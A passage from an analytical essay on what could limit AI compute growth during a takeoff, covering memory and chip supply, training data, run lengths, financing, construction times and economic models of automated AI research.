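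Even while memory was short, the amount of computing power sold grew 2.5-fold a year. Manufacturers can convert production lines for ordinary phone and PC memory to make high-bandwidth memory, and much of the extra supply in 2024 came from this. Conversion gives them some flexibility for a few years but leaves less memory for other buyers.

Advanced logic is likely to be the next constraint. In 2025 the four designers took more than 90% of the world's packaging and high-bandwidth memory but only about 12% of its advanced logic, by Epoch AI's estimate. Phones, PCs and other products used the rest, and AI companies could outbid their makers for it. AI companies have started to need more advanced logic. NVIDIA's Rubin chips will use TSMC's 3-nanometre process, one of its most advanced. TSMC had raised output on that process to between 160,000 and 175,000 wafers a month by the second quarter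 of 2026, but this still could not meet demand, according to TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026). In June, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said, "We are trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*, 2026). The shortage persisted into September (Chen, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, 2026).

If the amount of computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year and chips get 1.44 times faster, AI needs about 1.74 times as many wafers each year. In 2024 Epoch expected the supply of advanced wafers to grow by only 5–20% a year. At those rates, AI's share of them would rise from 12% to 100% in roughly four to six years, between about 2029 and 2031, leaving no other buyers to outbid. This would happen sooner if faster chips are also bigger and so use more of each wafer. One commenter on the 2025 forum post *Slowdown After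 2028* expected factory capacity to start causing trouble around 2028.

After that, supply could grow only as fast as new factories and better chips allow, which is between 1.5-fold and 1.7-fold a year on Epoch's 2024 figures. Another commenter on the same post independently guessed 1.56-fold, from 30% more chips and 20% better performance. The true figure may be higher, since TSMC is now building much faster than it was in 2024. It has nearly 25 construction projects, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a report on its October earnings call. But one addition, a 3-nanometre factory in Tainan, will not begin volume production until the first half of 2028.

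### Training data

Larger models need more data. Under the widely used "Chinchilla" rule, which Google DeepMind researchers derived from training experiments, a developer should use about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Data and parameters then grow in proportion, so training compute grows with the square of the data. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need about 800 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated that the public web holds around 500 trillion, and that images and video could add the equivalent of another 400 trillion.

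The squared relationship between data and compute also explains why the range for data is so wide. Epoch estimated that developers would have the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens by 2030. That fiftyfold range in tokens becomes a more than 2,000-fold range in compute.

*Slowdown After 2028* argues that text will run short sooner than the Chinchilla rule suggests. Many current models are sparse, meaning they use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. This saves compute, but a model that uses one parameter in 32 needs about six times as many tokens per parameter in use as a dense model. The post estimates that a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP would need 1,400 trillion tokens. The largest datasets disclosed by early 2025 had about 40 trillion. Experiments suggest that repeating text about five times works nearly as well as using new text, and that the benefit fades after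 about fifteen repetitions. Even 100 trillion tokens would have to be repeated fourteen times to be just enough, and that much repetition would not work very well.

Epoch AI's 2025 report agreed that developers might exhaust public text before 2027. But by 2025 developers had begun to train models on problems with checkable answers, for which the models generate most of the data themselves. The Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek R1 generated trillions of tokens from tens of millions written by people. Generated data works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. It is still uncertain whether it can replace human text for every kind of ability.

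In the 2024 study, Epoch estimated that producing a good synthetic dataset would take about as much compute as training on it, which would double the total. When compute grows fivefold a year, a doubling takes about five months. If that estimate is anywhere near right, running out of text would add expense and delay, and make AI companies more dependent on compute.

### Communication delay within a run

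Adding chips speeds up a training run only if they can work in parallel, and some of the work has to happen in sequence. Each layer of a model uses the output of the layer before it, and each batch of training text has to pass forward and then back through all the layers before the next batch can start. Bigger batches get more done in each pass, but past a certain size the extra text adds little. The minimum length of a run is therefore the time for one pass multiplied by the number of batches, however many chips it uses.

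Epoch AI built its estimate up from single operations. On an NVIDIA A100, an older chip, a matrix multiplication takes at least 4.5 microseconds, and sharing the result among the eight chips of one server takes another 9.2. Each layer repeats this pair of steps eight times per batch, which takes 110 microseconds. If a run lasts at most nine months, the number of layers grows with the cube root of model size, and batches stay at 60 million tokens, the largest possible run is about 6 × 10^31 FLOP. Very large models would have to spread each layer over many servers, and the slower communication between servers lowers the limit to 7 × 10^30. Epoch AI then allowed for bigger batches and other uncertainties to get its range of 3 × 10^30 to 10^32.

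At fivefold growth from Nesov's 2026 estimate, training runs would not reach the bottom of that range until about 2031. The limit should have risen by then. Epoch suggested linking more chips closely together as one remedy, and NVIDIA's Blackwell systems already connect 72 in a rack instead of eight in a server.

### Why runs will stop getting longer

A developer short of chips can train for longer. The length of training runs has been growing 1.4-fold a year, but Epoch AI finds that runs longer than about nine months are wasteful. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so a rival who starts later can use better ones and finish at the same time with a better model.

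Suppose a company wants to finish a model on a fixed date and has to choose when to start. A run of T years gets T years of computing, but it uses the methods and chips available on its first day. Epoch's figures are that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that chips deliver 1.35 times as much computing per dollar. Together that is about a fourfold improvement, so starting a year earlier means using tools a quarter as good. The effective compute of the finished run is proportional to

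T × 4.05^(−T)

which is highest when T = 1 / ln 4.05 = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. That is Epoch's central estimate, with a 90% interval from 6.1 to 14.2 months. On the current trend runs would reach it around May 2027, though Epoch's interval for the date goes from August 2025 to September 2029.

The peak is quite flat. By the same formula, a run of six months or a year achieves 94% of the best result, a run of two months about half, and a run of two years slightly less than that. So developers have little reason to extend runs to 8.6 months, and many reasons not to, such as wanting to release a new model. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that, according to recent reports, leading runs had settled at around two months. If so, growth from longer runs may already have ended, though developers could still extend runs from two months to 8.6 and get a one-time increase of more than four times in training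 compute from the same chips.

If training runs stop getting longer and nothing replaces that growth, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year (5 / 1.4) instead of fivefold. Measured in orders of magnitude, the annual gain would fall by about a fifth, from 0.70 to 0.55. To maintain fivefold growth, developers would have to increase the computing power behind each run fivefold a year instead of 3.6-fold, either by building faster or by connecting more sites. They would have to do this while memory makers and TSMC cannot meet current demand.

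A takeoff would make training runs even shorter. If AI researchers raised algorithmic progress from threefold to tenfold a year, the optimal run length would fall to about four and a half months, because developers would gain more by waiting for better methods before starting a run. Each run would get only about half as much compute from the same chips as the optimal run at threefold progress.

### How far away the final limits are

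The final upper bound is much further off. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a rough research note from Forethought, estimates how many orders of magnitude effective compute could still grow before reaching it.

Davidson and colleagues base their estimate for chip technology on the energy that computation requires. Landauer's principle sets a minimum amount of energy for erasing one bit of information. At room temperature, one joule is enough for at most about 3 × 10^20 erasures. An 8-bit operation turns two 8-bit numbers into one, so it loses eight bits, and the intermediate steps lose a few more. At ten erasures per operation, the limit is 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. Davidson and colleagues take today's figure to be about 10^13, which is 6.5 orders of magnitude below the limit. An H100 performs about 3 × 10^12 FLOP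 per joule in 8-bit arithmetic, which would make the gap seven orders of magnitude. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle exceed this limit.

Only about two of those orders of magnitude are within reach of current chip technology, based on an estimate that a 200-fold improvement is possible. Epoch AI's 2025 report gives a more cautious figure of at least 50-fold. Even a 50-fold improvement would take almost 16 years if energy efficiency rose 1.28-fold per year, the rate Epoch assumed in 2024.

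Energy is the limit on chip production. Davidson and colleagues estimated that AI chips used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity and that this share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could increase the energy available to the economy about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would multiply the energy available for AI chips by 300,000, or about five orders of magnitude, and capturing all the sun's output in space would add nine more. AI now draws tens of gigawatts by Epoch AI's count, roughly 1% of world electricity, so its share may be able to rise only another ten- or thirtyfold.

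The estimate for software, about 13 orders of magnitude, is much less certain. A human brain does about 10^24 FLOP in a lifetime of learning. Davidson and colleagues compare this with an assumed future model trained on 10^29 FLOP and conclude that AI could become at least 100,000 times more efficient. They then add between four and twelve orders of magnitude because people learn from poor data, spend little of their lives studying, and have brains that did not evolve for the purpose. The gap to the brain is three orders of magnitude instead of five if it is measured from Nesov's figure for the largest run of 2026. The estimate also assumes that a FLOP in a brain and a FLOP on a chip are comparable, and nobody knows whether they are.

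The estimates add up to 13 orders of magnitude of possible improvement from software alone, 19 if chips also get better, and 24 if there are also more chips, powered from Earth. Even if the individual figures are wrong by several orders of magnitude, the final limit is still far away.

### Which limit comes first

In 2024 Epoch expected power to be the first physical limit on compute growth, but so far memory seems to have become a limit first. Customers are paying for memory production years in advance, which would make little sense if they had no electricity for the finished chips. The order could still change. Investors also worry about delays in data-centre construction, and new memory plants may well open before new transmission lines.

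Either way, the shortage slows growth without stopping it. At 2.5-fold growth a year, the world's computing power would roughly quadruple during an eighteen-month takeoff. Even at 1.6-fold, roughly the rate to expect once AI uses most of the supply of advanced logic chips, it would double.

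## Financial limits and construction times

Epoch AI's 2024 study found that one training run might be able to draw 6 gigawatts by 2030. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the cost of a gigawatt of AI data centre at up to $50 billion, according to The Information. Epoch AI gives a lower figure of about $35 billion for the 1.1-gigawatt site that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle. At those prices, 6 gigawatts would cost between $190 billion and $300 billion. Investors would have to start paying years before the training run, and commit most of the money before anyone knew what the resulting model could earn. Compute growth could therefore slow well before it reached physical limits.

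### Why larger projects take longer

Edelman and Ho made the most detailed case for such a slowdown in a September 2025 article for Epoch AI. They expect investors to pay for perhaps ten times more compute, wait to see what the new models earn, and then decide whether to pay for the next tenfold increase. More compute has reliably produced better models, so an investor who expected this to continue might in theory pay for a thousandfold increase at once. However, the second phase of xAI's Colossus data centre needed nearly $10 billion of hardware, and a thousand times as much would cost at least $10 trillion. Investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024.

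Each stage also takes longer than the one before, because larger amounts of compute require slower kinds of construction. Edelman and Ho estimate the lead time, from planning a project to deploying the model, for each level of investment.

| What the company has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rent chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
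| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Get a chip factory substantially upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Get a new leading-edge chip factory built | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The lead time rises from almost nothing at $30 million to four or five years at $300 billion. That range spans four tenfold steps, so their rule is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year. They apply it to OpenAI, which in 2025 probably had over $15 billion worth of compute and was increasing that amount 2.2-fold a year. If that rate held, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. With lengthening lead times, it would reach that amount around 2035.

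A simple calculation gives much the same delay. If each 2.2-fold increase takes one year at first, and this period lengthens by a year for every tenfold increase in compute, getting from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes about ten years instead of a little over five. Growth falls to 1.5-fold a year by the time the compute is worth $150 billion, and to 1.3-fold near the end. The delay depends heavily on how quickly the period lengthens, however. Edelman and Ho concede that a tenfold increase might add only four months, which would reduce the delay to less than two years.

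Edelman and Ho make several other concessions. Their argument applies to a company's whole compute stock, so training compute could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if companies gave training a larger share. Lead times can also shrink. xAI built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, developers can apply for permits before they have funding, and a willing government could avoid some delays by spending more. Robots and AI-designed projects might also speed up construction, though Edelman and Ho call this very speculative. And investors might not need to wait for a finished product if they could use better benchmarks or revenue forecasts to estimate a model's value earlier.

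This last concession matters most for a takeoff. If AI systems were visibly doing the work of an AI company's researchers, few investors would insist on another year of sales before paying for the next data centre, but they would still have to wait for it to be built.

### The forecast after a year

Construction times in 2026 have been near the fast end of the table. Epoch AI now puts the time to build a gigawatt data centre at 2.1 years, and GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports a range from just over a year to about 3.6 years. Five such sites were due to open in 2026, according to Quartz (2026), and xAI was aiming to get Colossus 2 to a gigawatt in 12 months. The expected opening of Meta's Hyperion has also moved earlier. Edelman and Ho put it in late 2029 or 2030, a lead time of four to five years, but Epoch AI now gives January 2028.

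These build times cover only part of the lead times in the table. Epoch AI counts from when satellite images or permits show that work on the land has begun until the site's total power reaches a gigawatt. This excludes the months a developer spends beforehand finding a site, raising money and arranging a power supply, and the time to train and release a model afterwards. By Edelman and Ho's measure, the lead time for a gigawatt site is probably closer to three years than to two.

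Spending has not slowed. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows capital spending by the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, rising 73% from $241 billion in 2024 to $416 billion in 2025, then 87% to $777 billion in 2026. OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending on compute has also grown more than 2.2-fold a year.

The companies have also been willing to commit money in advance. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX* that at the end of September Google's parent, Alphabet, had promised suppliers $924 billion in future purchases and owed another $152 billion, mostly on leases that had not started. These commitments are hard to reconcile with the claim that investors wait for results before each step. They do fit the claim that construction is slow, since companies that face long waits have to order early. Late construction has already slowed Microsoft's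 growth somewhat. The company cut its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion because outside firms were late in delivering data centres.

The evidence so far counts against the staged-investment part of the forecast and does little to test the rest. Edelman and Ho expect new chip factories to cause the longest delays, and AI companies are only now reaching the scale at which they need them.

### How companies are paying

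Until recently, the big cloud companies could pay for data centres out of the cash their businesses generated. Epoch AI found that from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle grew about 70% a year, while their cash from operations grew about 23% a year. If those trends continued, the five companies' combined free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending) would reach zero around the third quarter of 2026.

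The forecast was about right. According to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, free cash flow in that quarter was minus $33.5 billion at Amazon, minus $9.1 billion at Alphabet and minus $2.1 billion at Meta, while Microsoft's was still positive at $18.6 billion. On Epoch AI's trends, Alphabet would have gone negative in early 2027 and Meta in the third quarter of that year, so both did so sooner than projected, though a $5.2 billion European Union fine accounts for more than half of Alphabet's shortfall. By Fitzgerald's count, the four companies together still had $62 billion of free cash flow over the previous twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

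A company with negative free cash flow can keep building if investors will lend to it or buy its shares. Alphabet raised $85 billion by issuing shares, and Amazon and NVIDIA sold bonds, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. Yicai reports that the rating agency S&P Global expects free operating cash flow at six of the biggest spenders to be negative in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029. If so, outside investors would have to keep supplying money for several years. The five companies in Epoch AI's analysis are all profitable, because accounting rules spread the cost of a data centre over its working life. Their profits make them much better borrowers than their cash flow alone would suggest.

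AI developers have less of a record to borrow against. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) looks at how Anthropic managed it. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion programme of data centres when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Lenders have since provided nearly all of that amount:

- They committed $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips. A company set up for the purpose owns the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, guarantees $30 billion of the debt.
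- They lent another $15.2 billion to build five data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. The tenant is Fluidstack, a data-centre company that supplies Anthropic, and Google will cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. Its case is persuasive about what lenders would accept in early 2026, but those lenders were mostly relying on guarantees from Broadcom and Google. Only $4.5 billion of the chip debt has no guarantee, and it pays 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the rest, partly because the guaranteed lenders also get repaid first. Suppliers can't extend guarantees without limit, and one of these two now has negative free cash flow.

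AI companies' revenue has grown quickly. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026, and OpenAI's had passed $25 billion by February 2026. AI companies still often run at a loss, largely because they spend so much on research and on capacity for future models. Serving existing models is profitable on its own, with gross margins of perhaps 50–70%. A company that ran short of money could move chips from research to paying customers within months. It might survive comfortably that way, but its research compute would shrink even if its total compute stayed the same.

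### The fall in AI shares

The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite index reached a record on October 6, 2026, and then AI shares began to fall. The worst days came just after the midterm elections, in which many voters backed limits on data centres. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) reports that investors feared the Democrats' victory would hold up construction. UBS analysts estimated that pauses in building could put at risk about 30% of the data-centre capacity expected to open in the United States in 2028. CoreWeave and Nebius, smaller firms that rent out AI chips, had lost half or more of their value in a month, and the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default rose to a record.

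Later in November the Nasdaq fell 10% in a week, its steepest weekly drop since 2020, according to *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026). Some of the drop had little to do with the value of compute, since Huang had left NVIDIA amid a personal scandal (the board soon reinstated him) and interest rates were rising. By December 1 the S&P 500 had lost all its gains for the year, according to *Sharp AI Stocks Sell-Off Leads To S&P 500 Correction* (Faridi, 2026). Shares dropped again on December 4 as investors asked whether AI revenue could cover the industry's commitments, according to *AI Revenue Questions Accompany Nearly 2% Nasdaq Composite Drop* (EconoTimes, 2026).

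The fall has hurt some companies' access to money more than others'. *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Anthropic first sold shares to the public during the fall, in the largest such offering ever, and that its shares rose on November 25 while those of infrastructure companies kept sliding. The trouble is concentrated among the companies that build data centres. Shares in Cipher Digital, the developer of one of the five data centres for Anthropic, fell more than 14% in a single day. Croucher reports that NVIDIA, which has backed loans for its customers' data centres, now says it will be "disciplined and selective" about doing so. If other suppliers follow, the kind of financing that worked for Anthropic in early 2026 will be harder to repeat.

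At the end of October, the four largest spenders still planned capital spending of $720–740 billion for 2026, and several expected a significant increase in 2027. They announced those plans before the November falls, so their statements in early 2027 will be the first good evidence of whether the falls have changed their plans.

Even a full crash would leave the existing chips in place. In the late 1990s, telecom companies borrowed heavily to build networks. Many went bankrupt, but the networks stayed in use and demand eventually caught up. AI hardware would not last as long. Servers and networking equipment make up about 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure, and the company expects them to last around six years. A crash would therefore slow the growth of the world's compute without reducing the amount available for a takeoff in the following year or two.

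### If funding stops growing

Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028*, written in spring 2025, gives a date for when money runs out. It compares the 24,000 chips that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with the 400,000 to 500,000 much faster ones planned for 2026 at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. The computing power of a leading training system would increase about 160-fold over those four years, or 3.55-fold a year. Cheaper computing accounts for roughly 1.4-fold a year of this, and higher spending for most of the rest.

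Abilene would cost $22–28 billion, and the cost of such systems was rising 2.35-fold a year. At that rate, the leading system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considers borderline plausible. It would cost $770 billion in 2030, which probably can't happen unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Once spending levels off, a training system can grow only as fast as computing gets cheaper, which is 1.4-fold a year. The 2,000-fold growth of 2022 to 2028 would then take 22 years to repeat.

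One commenter on the post suggested that NVIDIA's large profit margins could shrink, so the same money would buy more computing, but Nesov calculates that even eliminating them would shorten the 22 years by less than three. Another pointed out that if chip sales stopped growing, so would chip makers' research budgets, and the price of computing might then fall more slowly. In the discussion, Nesov allowed for some continued growth in spending and moved the end date from 2050 to about 2045.

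The 2028 figure no longer looks extravagant, since Amazon alone plans capital spending of $220 billion in 2026, though across many sites and uses. The 2030 figure still looks extravagant, because one training system would cost about as much as all the hyperscalers together spent in 2026. Financial analysts also seem to expect spending to level off. Vanguard reports a consensus forecast that hyperscaler spending will reach about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stay between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year until 2030. If a dollar continues to buy 1.49 times as much computing power each year, purchases of compute would grow about 2.1-fold in 2027 and only about 1.5-fold a year after that.

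Analysts have been poor at predicting this spending, however. Their consensus for 2026 rose from roughly $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). A flat forecast from 2027 onwards may mean only that few analysts are willing to predict another doubling.

The main reply to Nesov is that AI revenue may grow fast enough to pay for the larger systems. Suppose a company borrowed $770 billion at 5.75% and repaid it over five years, the length of Anthropic's chip lease. It would owe about $180 billion a year, nearly four times Anthropic's annualized revenue in May 2026, and would also have to pay for electricity, staff and everything else. Anthropic's revenue has grown fivefold in five months, so revenue large enough to cover these expenses is at least conceivable by 2030, though it would have seemed absurd in 2025.

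Whether AI can earn enough to fund continued compute growth depends on how capable it becomes. Nesov reasons that a product of modest use to everyone in the world brings in around $100 billion a year, as those of today's technology giants do, and that this would not be enough. AI that could do much of people's work would compete for a share of the tens of trillions of dollars that employers pay in wages.

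A shortage of money can't be relied on to slow a takeoff. Funding is most likely to run out if AI disappoints its customers, and in that case a fast takeoff is less likely anyway. If AI systems can do most of an AI company's research, they can probably also do a lot of other well-paid work, and investors will want to pay for more compute. Construction times would then limit compute growth more than funding would.

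### An earlier forecast

Researchers have predicted an end to rapid compute growth before. Lohn and Musser (2022) calculated what it would cost, at Google's cloud prices, to keep training compute on OpenAI's trend of doubling every 3.4 months. Their report, *AI and Compute*, was published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

| Date | Cost of the largest run, if the trend had continued |
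| --- | --- |
| End of 2021 | over $450 million |
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion, the cost of the National Ignition Facility, an American fusion laboratory |
| May 2023 | $13 billion, the cost of finding the Higgs boson |
| October 2024 | $450 billion, the Apollo programme's yearly share of GDP applied to today's economy |
| June 2026 | more than the entire GDP of the United States |

Even if the compute a dollar buys doubled every two years, the last date would move only to May 2027. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, and perhaps already had. They also expected chip shortages, and thought that splitting a model's training over more and more chips might be the main obstacle. In their view, future progress would have to rely more on better algorithms and specialised applications than on large increases in compute.

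They were right that the trend would not continue. If it had, a training run in July 2025 would have required about 4.5 × 10^29 FLOP, roughly 900 times the compute used to train Grok 4. But OpenAI's choice of models had exaggerated the trend, which made this an easy prediction.

Lohn and Musser were wrong about what would come next. Training compute kept growing about fivefold a year, and scale remained central to AI progress. They estimated that a model a hundred times the size of GPT-3 would take at least 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP and cost about $200 million. The year they published, OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about half that much compute. The largest system they described used 4,480 chips, but by 2024 developers were training on about 100,000. The limits they identified were real, but companies spent far more to get past them than seemed likely in early 2022.

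Lohn and Musser's method gives a similar result for today's slower trend. They cite $4.6 million as a realistic cost for training GPT-3 in 2020, and training costs have since risen 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a single run would cost $233 billion around the start of 2029. That was 1% of American GDP in 2021, a threshold that Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* uses for the same purpose. Less than four years later, a run would cost as much as all of that GDP. The current growth rate therefore can't continue either, but the calculation doesn't show whether growth will then slow to threefold a year or to 1.5-fold.

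## Economic models of AI research when compute is fixed

Slow construction, scarce memory or a loss of funding could each reduce compute growth, but none would slow a takeoff much if AI progress could speed up without new chips. To study that possibility, economists and forecasters assume that compute stops growing when AI takes over AI research, and work out whether progress would then speed up or die away.

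### The research equation

Most of these models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it gives the rate at which algorithmic efficiency, A, improves:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant measuring its productivity. The exponent λ is at most one because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output. The exponent β is positive because researchers find the easy ideas first. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, δ × L^λ × A^(−β), which falls as A rises. A fixed number of human researchers would therefore improve efficiency by a smaller percentage each year.

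AI researchers are different because better algorithms increase their number. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how this changes the equation. If AI does all the research, the labour available is compute multiplied by efficiency, or L = C × A. The growth rate of efficiency then becomes

δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

The return to research effort is the ratio λ/β, usually written r. With compute C fixed, growth speeds up as A rises if r is above one, and slows down if r is below one.

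Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) expresses this condition in terms that researchers can compare with data. It defines r as the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress therefore accelerates only if r is greater than 1.

One example starts with enough chips to run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. The pace after that depends on how much harder the next doubling is.

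| Doubling of efficiency | AI researchers | Papers needed, tripling each time | Time | Papers needed, rising by half each time | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 months | 6.75 | 0.8 months |

If the number of papers needed triples each time efficiency doubles, r is about 0.63 and progress slows toward a stop. If the number rises by half, r is about 1.7, and the doublings come so quickly that efficiency would become infinite after eight months. The physical limits on computation or some other constraint would stop it before then, but the equation could describe progress well for many doublings first.

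When r is below 1, progress slows over time but can still be fast at first. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Efficiency then rises 32-fold in ten months, faster than the recent growth in effective compute of about fifteenfold a year. If r is 3, the four doublings after the first month take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

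The assumption that the first doubling takes only a month matters a great deal. Eth and Davidson put the recent doubling time at about six months and guess that a huge AI workforce would cut it to one or two months. If it stayed at six months, an r of 0.7 would give only an eightfold gain in the first two years. A fast takeoff on fixed compute can therefore come from either a high r or a big initial jump in the research workforce.

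### What past research suggests about r

To estimate r, researchers compare how fast algorithms have improved with how fast the effort put into them has grown. Eth and Davidson cite central estimates of 1.4 for image recognition, 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard optimisation method) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. They consider the image recognition estimate, which ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, the most relevant. They raise the figures to allow for improvements that the data leave out, such as better fine-tuning and new abilities, and their best guess is about 1 to 4. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses newer central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI.

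These estimates come from years in which compute was also growing. If more chips helped researchers make faster progress, the estimates overstate how much the researchers themselves contributed. Eth and Davidson accept this and, by judgement rather than calculation, lower their range to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed compute stock. This moves the middle of the range close to one, the threshold between a fizzle and an explosion.

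### How many AI researchers the same chips can run

The chips that train a model can then run a very large number of copies of it. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and running the model takes about two. A cluster can therefore process about three times as many tokens per second when running a model as when training it, whatever the model's size.

Llama 3.1 was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its 16,000 H100s, running at 40% of their rated speed, would have processed 2.6 million tokens a second and finished in about 70 days. If they ran the trained model at the same efficiency, they could generate nearly 8 million tokens a second, enough for about 600,000 copies each writing ten words a second. Eth and Davidson similarly estimated hundreds of thousands of copies for the leading models of early 2025, and expected many millions within a few years.

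One copy of an AI system may not do as much work as one researcher. The first AI systems able to do all of AI research might need thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Chan and colleagues are more optimistic, calculating that one leading developer's current compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers if expert-level AI needs about as much compute to run as today's systems.

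If the number of chips is fixed, the number of AI researchers they can run grows as fast as efficiency improves. If the compute needed for a given piece of research falls by two-thirds each year, the same chips support three times as many AI researchers after one year and a hundred times as many after a little over four. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold, according to Chan and colleagues. A company may choose to run fewer AI researchers than it could, though, because they would compete with experiments for chips.

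### Adding compute as a second input

The equation so far uses compute only to run AI researchers. Research also needs compute for experiments, and economists have a standard way of combining two inputs that can partly replace each other. With equal weights on compute C and labour L, research output R is

R = (½ C^ρ + ½ L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is below one, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks to zero as labour grows without limit, leaving only the compute term. If both inputs start at one, research can never go faster than 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times its original pace.

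| Elasticity of substitution | Speed with 10× the labour | With 1,000× | With 1,000,000× | With unlimited labour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 2/3 | 2.3× | 3.8× | 4.0× | 4× |
| 5/6 | 2.8× | 10× | 24× | 32× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 32× | 1,000× | no limit |

Researchers at Epoch AI have used this kind of model to argue that a software intelligence explosion would slow down early. Their example was an elasticity of 0.7, an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing. At that value, research could go at most five or six times as fast as before, no matter how many AI researchers there were or how clever they were. Because ideas would still get harder to find, progress would slow down again once research neared that maximum speed.

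An elasticity of one removes the ceiling but doesn't guarantee acceleration. If compute and labour have equal weights, research output is the square root of their product, so doubling the number of AI researchers raises it by only 41%. Progress would then accelerate on fixed compute only if r were above two, rather than above one. Two is the top of the range that Eth and Davidson give for a fixed stock, but they had already lowered that range to allow for scarce experiments, so combining it with the full increase in the threshold would count the same problem twice.

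Nobody knows which row of the table applies to AI. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) found that research labor can substitute for compute either easily or not at all, depending on how compute is measured.

### Davidson's case against a low ceiling

Davidson argues in Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks that figures from manufacturing make compute look like a tighter limit than it would be. In manufacturing studies, the ratio of labour to capital typically changes by about a factor of two, whereas a takeoff would change it by many orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because businesses need time to learn how to use a sudden abundance of labour well. Factories may take years to reorganise, but fast-thinking AI researchers might do it in days or weeks.

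The manufacturing data also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not smarter ones. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median guess was six times faster. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but if they are roughly right, raising every researcher to the level of the best employee would be enough to reach the ceiling implied by the manufacturing figure, without superhuman AI.

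Davidson finds any ceiling below tenfold implausible, and one below thirtyfold hard to believe. Abundant AI researchers could check every experiment for errors before running it, choose the most informative ones and stop each as soon as the answer was clear. They could also make each part of the training process more efficient, and work on prompting and fine-tuning, which need little compute. Washing-machine factories have no equivalent of running a smaller experiment. These are good reasons to expect a higher ceiling than in manufacturing, but the figures of ten and thirty come from Davidson's own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers. Davidson acknowledges that a sceptic can simply reply that the ceiling is lower.

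#### Cheaper experiments

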